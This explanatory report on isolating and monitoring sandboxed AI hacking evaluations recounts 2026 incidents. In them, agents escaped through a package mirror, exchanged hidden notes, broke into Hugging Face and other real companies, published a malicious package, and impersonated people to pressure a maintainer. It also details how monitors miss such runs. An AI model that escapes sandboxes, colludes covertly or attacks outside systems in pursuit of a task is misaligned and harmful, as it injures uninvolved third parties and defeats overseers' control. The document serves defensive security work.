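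A diagram like this includes only the connections that somebody knew about, so the company should build it from the firewall rules and cloud settings actually in force, then check it by trying forbidden connections from inside a sandbox. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, similarly advises organizations to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The company should repeat this work regularly, because a connection added for an unrelated reason can create a new path.

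### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got from a sandbox to the internet through a package mirror. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account is OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

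Each run had its own container without direct internet access. The containers installed software through OpenAI's internal installation of JFrog Artifactory, a package service that could access the internet. Many workloads shared the same Artifactory credential.

The problems began in May, during training and weeks before the intrusion. Agents whose tasks depended on missing files started leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, which required no exploit because the shared credential let them store files there. By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day, other agents got out through WebCache, a service that gave some workloads controlled access to web content, and used it to write to Hugging Face. An internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access around this time, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not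 realize that the agents' communication mattered.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run as unnecessary, so it continued. This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion, because its staff knew two weeks beforehand which evaluation and service were involved.

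Late on July 4, the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders then found that someone had administrator access. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over July 5 and 6, they switched to a rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

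These changes fixed the known flaws, but sandboxes could still send requests to Artifactory, and Artifactory could still contact the internet. Early on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. They also found a way to leave notes in Artifactory without a credential.

Blocking direct internet access was not enough. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to contact the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

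On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Between July 11 and July 13, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers. They took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters, or groups of machines managed together. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and stored files in someone else's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name.

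OpenAI detected suspicious activity around Artifactory on July 19, after agents had had internet access for more than 11 days. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day and connected them to the intrusion on July 20.

Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI, the two companies' evidence matched. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files. Its investigation also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside storage account. These matches make it very likely that both companies were investigating the same intrusion. However, both sides of the comparison come from OpenAI's report, and the matches don't independently confirm details such as the number of servers.

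On July 25, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its report a month later, after the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

### Unsolved tasks

The agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might host solutions to their evaluation tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. The share of unsolved tasks that came up was therefore about 47 times the share of the other 700:

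$$\frac{0.93 / 198}{0.07 / 700} \approx 47$$

This is strong evidence that agents looked for outside help mainly when they were stuck. It doesn't prove the tasks were impossible, because a task nobody has solved may just be very hard. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the notes when allowed to reason for longer, so difficulty was not the only cause.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents kept going even though most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read online that the evaluation also checked whether a model had used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for the proper solution. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

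An exploit agent at the payments company could easily get an impossible task too. If the audit agent's report is wrong, there is no flaw to exploit, and an agent that must produce a working exploit can succeed only by cheating. The job should therefore accept "no exploit found" as a normal result, with a list of what the agent tried. The limits of six hours and $200 also end a hopeless attempt. Both measures give the agent less reason to probe the network controls, though they don't replace those controls.

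### OpenAI's redesign

On July 20, OpenAI cut off all outbound network access for the affected research workloads and required them to run in small virtual machines. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. The technical report and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describe longer-term changes. In October, the company added an offline copy of web content. Most of these changes correspond to a weakness the agents had used.

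| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents took over the machine around their sandbox | High-risk or untrusted code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| Network controls stopped direct connections but not the route through Artifactory | One layer of network isolation at the sandbox and a separate one in the surrounding cluster, both covering internal as well as external destinations |
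| Many workloads shared one package service and one credential | OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services, restricted or isolated others, and reduced permanent access rights |
| Agents created public entry points to part of OpenAI's internal network | Technical controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or opening new routes out |
| Agents could write to outside sites through WebCache | Frontier models in training use stored web pages instead of the live internet |

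The fourth change, which is easy to neglect, is to restrict who can change the network rules. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters and used stolen credentials to create new connections between its internal systems and the internet. A firewall offers little protection if the system behind it holds a credential that can change the firewall's rules. At the payments company, only the job system should be able to create or change an exploit sandbox's network rules, and the sandbox should have no way to send requests to the job system.

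Two layers of network isolation help only if they fail for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a usable gap in a given month. If the gaps are unrelated, the chance of both layers having one in the same month is 1 in 10,000. But if one program writes the rules for both layers, and each month has a 1 in 500 chance of making a mistake that opens both, the combined risk is at least 1 in 500, which is at least 20 times higher. The two layers should therefore have different maintainers, software and credentials.

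### An offline copy of the web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced an offline copy of the web on October 23, about a month after another model in training had gained limited internet access. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models in training now use this copy. OpenAI saves and indexes a large number of real pages in advance, and the models search and browse those. APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) says this applies to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for all of the company's frontier models.

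程 (2026) points out in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* that models need practice at finding information and using websites. If OpenAI had dropped web tasks instead, its models would have missed this practice, and their training would no longer have resembled the work they do later.

An offline copy of web pages is safer than a proxy with a list of approved sites because no live site receives the model's requests. A form submitted on a stored page never leaves the environment, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could not have sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police that way. A model might still find somebody's exposed password in a stored page, but it would have no connection to use it on. Some systems called caches do contact live sites. OpenAI's earlier WebCache passed requests on to them, including requests that created and changed things there.

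Stored pages can still contain planted instructions. They can also contain the answers to evaluation tasks, so whoever builds the copy needs to find and remove those answers. The copy goes out of date, which matters for security work because new flaws and patches appear every day. A separate program can refresh it between runs, as long as the sandboxes can't send requests to that program.

OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which its strongest models attacked the new environment, still found weaknesses, which APPSO reports the company has fixed.

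### What stricter isolation costs

The most common problem is probably a missing package. An agent that finds it needs another library halfway through a job can no longer download it. At the payments company, the job can end with a request for the library. An engineer then checks it, adds it to the workspace and restarts the job. This is slower, but the work is predictable, and after a few jobs the workspace should contain almost everything an exploit for the refund service needs.

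Restricting network access can also make tests less realistic, because real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and rent servers. The UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to mirror the tools an attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real targets outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its internet controls. About two months later, it could resume most of its evaluation work.

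A less realistic test may underestimate what a model can do, and a company that relies on it may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. But internet access can make an agent look more capable than it is, because it may find the answer online. ExploitGym was meant to measure whether models could find and exploit flaws by themselves, but OpenAI's agents used the internet to look for solutions. A disconnected test measures that ability more accurately and is safer. Live access is most useful for testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including finding a victim and setting up servers.

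For OpenAI, the biggest drawback was probably delay. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other workloads had yet to move to the new environment. OpenAI describes the expense and delays as "great" but gives no figures. Some of the delay came from rebuilding a large system after an incident, and a company can avoid that portion by designing its network this way from the start.

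### The case for and against full disconnection

Some security specialists think that even a well-filtered network is too risky for testing the most capable models. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity business, argues that such tests now need a true air gap because agents will look for flaws in one layer of isolation and use them to reach the next. An air gap means running the model on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or to other computer systems.

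The five-node diagram supports this argument. With a package mirror, the sandbox's isolation depends on the mirror having no exploitable flaw, and nobody can prove that about a large program. OpenAI's July fix failed because it repaired individual flaws while more remained. If the test environment has no outside connection, a flaw in the mirror can't give an agent internet access. An air gap is also easier to check than a long list of firewall rules. Several of the specialists quoted are not neutral, because they work for companies that sell security products or testing services, but the argument doesn't depend on their authority.

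Full disconnection is difficult in practice, though, because an air-gapped test needs the model inside it. OpenAI can arrange this because it has its own models, but the payments company rents one, so its harness has to contact the model's provider over the internet. This creates a path from the sandbox through the harness to the provider. The company can restrict that path by having the harness treat everything from the sandbox as plain text, never open a link for the agent, and contact only the provider. It can remove the path only by running a model on its own machines, and that model may be less capable.

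Operators also need information from the test environment. APPSO notes that even OpenAI's offline training system keeps some outside connections for performance measurements, logs and identity checks. Cutting these off would make it harder to notice that an agent was misbehaving. A one-way link, which is hardware that only carries data out, would let operators receive logs without letting an agent download anything. But an agent could still leak secrets through the logs, and identity checks wouldn't work over the link because they need a reply.

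Another difficulty is that staff have to bring software updates into an air-gapped system by hand, so updates tend to arrive late. On July 19, OpenAI's agents took control of a machine through a publicly known Linux kernel flaw. A disconnected environment could easily have more such flaws, and agents could use them to interfere with other tests or with the programs that grade their work. An air gap protects outsiders, but the systems inside still need to be separated from one another. Staff also have to carry out the files that the agents produce, which are dangerous in exploit work.

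The case for an air gap is strongest when a laboratory tests its most capable models on hard, open-ended tasks with their safeguards switched off. A mistake in that setting can harm people who never agreed to take part, and the laboratory can run the model inside the isolated network. An offline copy of documentation, public vulnerability reports and common tools would restore much of the realism lost by cutting off the internet.

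The payments company has less to gain from a physical gap. Its exploit agent needs to produce one malformed refund file, which doesn't require the web. The company can limit the workspace's network connections to the practice target and the harness, cutting off the package mirror and every other shared service. If a test needs a response from a bank, a small program on the target can replay recorded answers. The harness is still connected to the outside, and it is the only such connection, so the company should keep it small, update it promptly, and run it on a machine that holds only the credential for the model.

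## Testing, monitoring and stopping a sandboxed run

Network rules protect outsiders only if the rules the operator intended are actually in force. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had been taking security tests on machines connected to the internet. Both Anthropic and the company running the tests had believed the machines were offline.

### Three incidents in six runs

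The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for AI developers, built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

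After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
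- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

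Claude relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a test stayed inside its sandbox. Anthropic started its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for up to three months.

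The same mistake affected other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that one of its models had also broken into a real website from Irregular's environment, after being told it had no internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that models from several customers targeted the same domain. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company name doesn't belong to anyone, but its check missed a little-known site.

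### How much blame belongs to the models

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as intended). A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more of the blame on the models. The preliminary investigation pointed to two problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to fit its earlier belief, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

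Mythos 5's run is the clearest example of motivated reasoning. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the organizations that vouched for the security of its connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It never reconsidered this conclusion, and when automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

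Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to excuse because, in all four of its runs, it eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The internal research model stopped when it determined that its target was unrelated to the challenge, but it had already broken in. That model was the newest of the three, which is encouraging, but the models faced different tasks, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison.

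Irregular doesn't think the incident reveals anything notable about any specific model, because the site lacked common protections and most frontier models could have exploited it. This is a reasonable argument about ability, but it doesn't explain why a model kept attacking a real company's systems after recognizing them. The open connection made the harm possible, and the models' judgement failed to prevent it. Improving that judgement requires training, but an operator can fix the connection today.

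### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem because it had deliberately given its agents internet access, for realism and so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

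In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Agents in separate runs also found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left in public. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because a person was alert.

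| | Anthropic's runs at Irregular | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the operators told the agents | That they had no internet access | Which networks to attack and which systems to avoid, but not how they could use the internet |
| Runs with unauthorized actions | 6 of 141,006 | 10 of 122 |
| How the operators found out | A review of old transcripts, up to three months later | A network alert, up to three days later |

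The two rates are not comparable because all of AISI's runs used one hard task with an open connection, while Anthropic's review covered many kinds of task, most of which probably gave Claude no reason to look outside. AISI also cautions that it can't say how likely this behaviour is in other settings, or exactly when its agents understood they were acting in the real world.

Publicity is a poor explanation for this case, although Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. AISI is a public body with no model to sell, and GitHub, where the agents posted their code, confirmed that they had broken its terms of service.

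### Checking every network path

Anthropic now asks every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to practices that Anthropic also follows itself. By default, the test runs in a sandbox that has no internet access and whose only outside connection is to the model. The tester must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

At Irregular, each company could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to use it. A small program inside the sandbox can try to look up an outside name and contact a public address the tester controls, as well as the tester's internal systems. All of these attempts should fail. The program should also try to contact the systems the agent is allowed to use, and those attempts should succeed. Otherwise, a tester could mistake a broken test program for a sealed sandbox.

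A month-old check needs to be repeated, because the environment or the world outside it may have changed. Irregular points out that people constantly register new domains, so a fictional company's name can become a real company's address after the tester has checked it. Irregular now plans to repeat its name checks before each run. A simpler protection is to give simulated systems names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

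The payments company can add the network check to its job system. After the workspace and the practice target start, the check confirms that the workspace can reach the refund service, that the harness can reach the workspace, and that no other connection works. If another connection does work, the job does not start.

### Trying to break out before the run

A network check finds only routes out of the sandbox that are already open, not weaknesses that a capable agent could exploit. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model under test look for those weaknesses. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox.

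The second sandbox is meant to contain a model that breaks out of the inner one and keep it off the tester's own network. It also makes sense to use the same model for the escape test and the evaluation, since a stronger model might escape a sandbox that a weaker one could not.

These tests have to be long, because an evaluation gives the model many chances. Suppose a model would find a way out in one run out of 1,000. Twenty test runs would probably miss the problem, but an evaluation of 1,000 runs would probably hit it:

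$$0.999^{20} \approx 98\% \text{ chance of missing it} \qquad 1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\% \text{ chance of an escape}$$

A successful escape shows that the sandbox has a hole, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure. Escape tests can also uncover other problems. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organization was running it, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An operator who finds such leaks in a supervised test can remove the names and dates before a higher-stakes run.

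After the July incidents, Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent transcripts from its internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach something outside it. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of other systems. This suggests that configuration mistakes are the more common problem, and they take much less effort to look for.

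### Making sure the task can be solved

Claude, like OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym, tended to look elsewhere when it was stuck. In four of the six runs Anthropic identified, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real company. The internal research model also started scanning the internet when it couldn't reach its target. Confirming that each target was online would have given the agents less reason to search elsewhere.

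AISI found a similar fault in its own evaluation. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the scope of the task. This only partly explains why agents went out of bounds, because they sometimes did so even when they had everything they needed.

Impossible tasks can also do damage earlier, during training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. All of the tool calls were simulated, so the experiment shows how such training can affect a model's tendencies but does not measure how often real attacks would follow.

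To test the setup for a capture-the-flag exercise, a person or a script follows the intended solution from start to finish in the same environment that the agent will use. The payments company can't do this because it doesn't know whether the refund bug is real, so "no exploit found" remains an acceptable answer. The company can still test the rest of the setup by sending an ordinary refund file from the workspace and confirming that the service replies, that the debugger attaches, and that a deliberate crash shows up in the logs.

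### Phrasing limits as instructions

Anthropic wants limits in a prompt written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access".

An instruction not to use the internet is safer than a statement that the model has no internet access, because the operator may have left the connection open by mistake. A model that has been told it has no access and then finds a website can conclude that the site is simulated and that attacking it is harmless. Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise for most of each run. The instruction still applies when the connection is open, so a model that reaches a real site has a clear reason to stop.

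A prompt should also forbid everything it doesn't mention, since the operator may forget to list something. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. The rest of the internet was in neither group. AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told not to deceive strangers online. For the payments company's exploit agent, the prompt could read: "Send refund files only to the practice target. Do not contact any other system. If the target does not respond, stop and report this."

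Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That is plausible, but it is a judgement made after the fact, and in Uppala's experiment models sometimes chose a tool even when the prompt prohibited it. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A good prompt makes accidents less likely, but some may still happen, and the firewall limits what they can reach.

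### What a monitor watches

Some failures will get past all of these checks, so a person or an automated monitor has to watch the run. Anthropic asks testers to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. An automated monitor can be a set of rules or another model. Any monitor has to account for the scope of the exercise, because breaking into a server may be the task in one run and a crime in another.

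Network traffic shows what the sandbox tried to contact, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Tool calls show what the agent did inside the sandbox. Written reasoning can reveal a problem before any harm is done, as when Mythos 5 considered whether its package would reach the real internet, but it is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic tries not to train models on their own written reasoning because this might teach them to hide it. This year it discovered that some training runs had used that reasoning by accident.

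OpenAI monitors in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Staging saves computing power because the investigators process only a small part of what the model produces.

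A monitor can also stop an action before it does harm. Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This would be the right design for the package that Mythos 5 published, because the package ran on 15 systems within an hour and a review the next morning would have been too late to prevent that.

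### From an alert to a halt

Suppose the payments company's exploit agent runs a command that tries to contact an address outside the company. The firewall blocks the connection and raises an alert, which the company could handle as follows.

1. The job system immediately freezes both virtual machines and stops sending the model's tool calls. Freezing preserves the contents of memory for an investigation.
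2. It pages the security engineer on duty and the engineer who approved the job. The message contains the job number, the refused address and the agent's latest commands.
3. Either engineer can end the job without asking anyone. Only the security engineer can resume it, and has to record a reason.
4. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the system pages a second security engineer. The job stays frozen.
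5. After an hour without a decision, the system ends the job and saves copies of the disks and logs.

With this design, a run stops if no signal arrives. The company loses at most one job if that decision is wrong, so it can freeze the run first and investigate afterward.

OpenAI's August rule gives people more time. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, a run could continue for about an hour after the system first detects concerning activity.

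The rule still improves on what happened in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents misusing a shared service and advised against stopping the run. Someone now has to show that a run is safe enough to continue, rather than argue that it is dangerous enough to stop. That person can be wrong, but doubt, disagreement and unanswered pages should all lead to a pause.

The rule does not stop a run by itself, however. On September 20, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, five times as long as the rule gives people to clear an alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company announced a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

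The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, by which point people may have spent 30 minutes deciding. If they take the full 30 minutes, the halt accounts for under 2% of the total response time. A faster switch helps most if a monitor can use it automatically, or if one person on duty can use it without calling a meeting.

A program that the agent has already started can keep running in the sandbox after the model's output stops, so a halt should freeze the machines as well. Even then, nothing in the sandbox can recall what has already left it. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

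AISI responded quickly once it had an alert. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Stopping every run was sensible because agents in other runs had been picking up what the first one left behind.

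*Securing AI testing environments* advises operators to test their emergency shutdown. The payments company can do this every month by running a harmless job that tries to contact a forbidden address. The drill shows whether the alert fires, whether the page reaches someone, and how many minutes pass before the machines freeze. It can also reveal outdated contacts on the paging list, such as an engineer who has left the company.

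### False alarms

Monitoring a hacking test is unusually hard because the agent is supposed to act like an attacker. Irregular, which runs such tests, reports that existing tools flag most of the legitimate activity in its evaluations. The real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. People can't read everything, because customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours from thousands of simulations or more.

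Anthropic's figures show how quickly false alarms pile up. Imagine a monitor that catches all six bad runs but also flags 1% of the other 141,000. The share of its alarms that are real would be

$$\frac{6}{6 + 0.01 \times 141{,}000} \approx 0.4\%$$

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,416 alarms would need 236 hours to find six incidents. After the first few hundred false alarms, the reviewer might well dismiss a real one. Similarly, in Anthropic's checks on its training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer than they should have been.

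The best remedy is to look for events that almost never happen in honest work, such as the sandbox trying to contact an address that isn't on its list. Exploiting a server is a poor signal because an exploit agent does it in nearly every run. If a rule flagged only 1 in 10,000 ordinary runs, the same 141,000 runs would produce about 14 false alarms, and 6 of the 20 alarms would be real. A model-based monitor is still necessary for harm done through permitted connections, but it can be less sensitive when simple rules cover the boundary.

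Operators can also start with strict controls and relax them as they learn. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI did this when it returned a model to limited internal use. Its first controls were deliberately conservative, and it later adjusted them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI also described a close call that involved no attack, so a monitor that looked only for hacking might have missed it. Faced with many stuck processes, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that group of containers. The command timed out and never ran.

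### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power those models use to produce their output, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The 20% applies only to monitored inference, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, for example, monitoring would add 10% to its total inference compute.

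At the same rate, an exploit job that used its full $200 would cost the payments company another $40. This is cheap compared with an engineer's time, let alone an incident. The company can also get a lot of protection for almost nothing by checking each connection against a list of two, which doesn't require a model. Keeping someone on duty to answer pages overnight costs more. A company without overnight cover could run its exploit jobs only during working hours.

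### Runs that nobody watches

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had monitoring before their incidents, but it was directed at other activity. OpenAI had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The model that escaped in July was not being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It also monitors all use of its newer Astra model that involves tools.

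Anthropic monitored its internal coding agents but paid less attention to evaluations, and least of all to those run by other companies. It watched some high-risk evaluations live. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 5% sample of the transcripts would have had a $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%, chance of including at least one of the six bad runs.

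AISI detected its incident through general network monitoring, which was not designed to track evaluations. The unsanctioned activity had started on July 25, three days before the alert. A monitor configured with the task's scope could have flagged it much sooner.

A company can therefore look for runs that nobody is watching, starting with those where an agent can execute code. It should also measure how often its monitor works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers poorly understand how well they work, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. The monthly drill gives the payments company a few data points about its monitor. Twenty drills without a miss would be reassuring, but a monitor that misses one event in ten would pass all twenty about 12% of the time.

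### What AISI changed before it resumed testing

AISI promised to make three changes before restarting its paused evaluations: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of each evaluation, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On October 1, AISI announced that it had made all three with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, and described the work as a first phase.

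Researchers now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas it used to be the default for this kind of test. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have limited the connection here but chose not to.

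The new monitoring can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. The design changes include checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. AISI also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its task, and to limit in advance what it could do.

Evaluations that don't test hacking also need these precautions. In October 2026, agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, in three events during another company's alignment evaluation. An operator could easily have classed that evaluation as low-risk. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

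## How growing hacking ability changes the controls

How well a sandbox contains an agent depends on how good the agent is at hacking. The payments company's virtual machines and firewall probably contain flaws that nobody has found, and these do no harm as long as the agent can't find them either. Switching to a model that is better at hacking can therefore weaken the sandbox even if nobody changes it.

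The chance that a run breaks through a boundary has two factors:

$$P(\text{break}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

A model that is better at hacking is more likely to succeed when it tries to escape its sandbox. Its training, its instructions and the difficulty of its task all affect how often it tries. If it tries as often as the previous model did, an unchanged sandbox is therefore less likely to contain it. Hacking ability matters less if somebody left a connection open, because almost any model can use it, or if there is no connection to use.

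### What ExploitGym tests

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. *ExploitGym*, published by Wang, Schiller and colleagues in May 2026, measures how well agents turn known flaws into working exploits. Its 898 tasks come from real software, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel.

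The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has to build an exploit that runs code it has no permission to run, and prove this by retrieving a random flag that only such code can read. A judge agent then reads the transcript to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

In the main experiment, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task. The developers' safety filters were off, and so were standard defences such as randomized memory addresses. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with these defences on.

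| Model | Flags retrieved | Exploits that used the intended flaw | Exploits that worked with standard defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Standard defences stopped most of the exploits, so they are still worth having. But the two best models got past them dozens of times, and a successful exploit by GPT-5.5 took about 50 minutes and cost about $23 on average. The payments company's limits of six hours and $200 are far above both figures.

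The kernel tasks are the most relevant to sandboxes, because the agent's code started inside a restricted process and had to break out by exploiting the kernel underneath. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 22 of the 193 tasks, falling to 8 with standard defences on, and Mythos Preview in 12, falling to 3. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 succeeded once each, and the other three models never did. A sandbox of this kind would therefore have failed at least once against four of the seven models, and far more often against the best two. The test made escape easier by telling the agent where to look and by using kernels with known flaws, which is a good reason to install kernel patches quickly.

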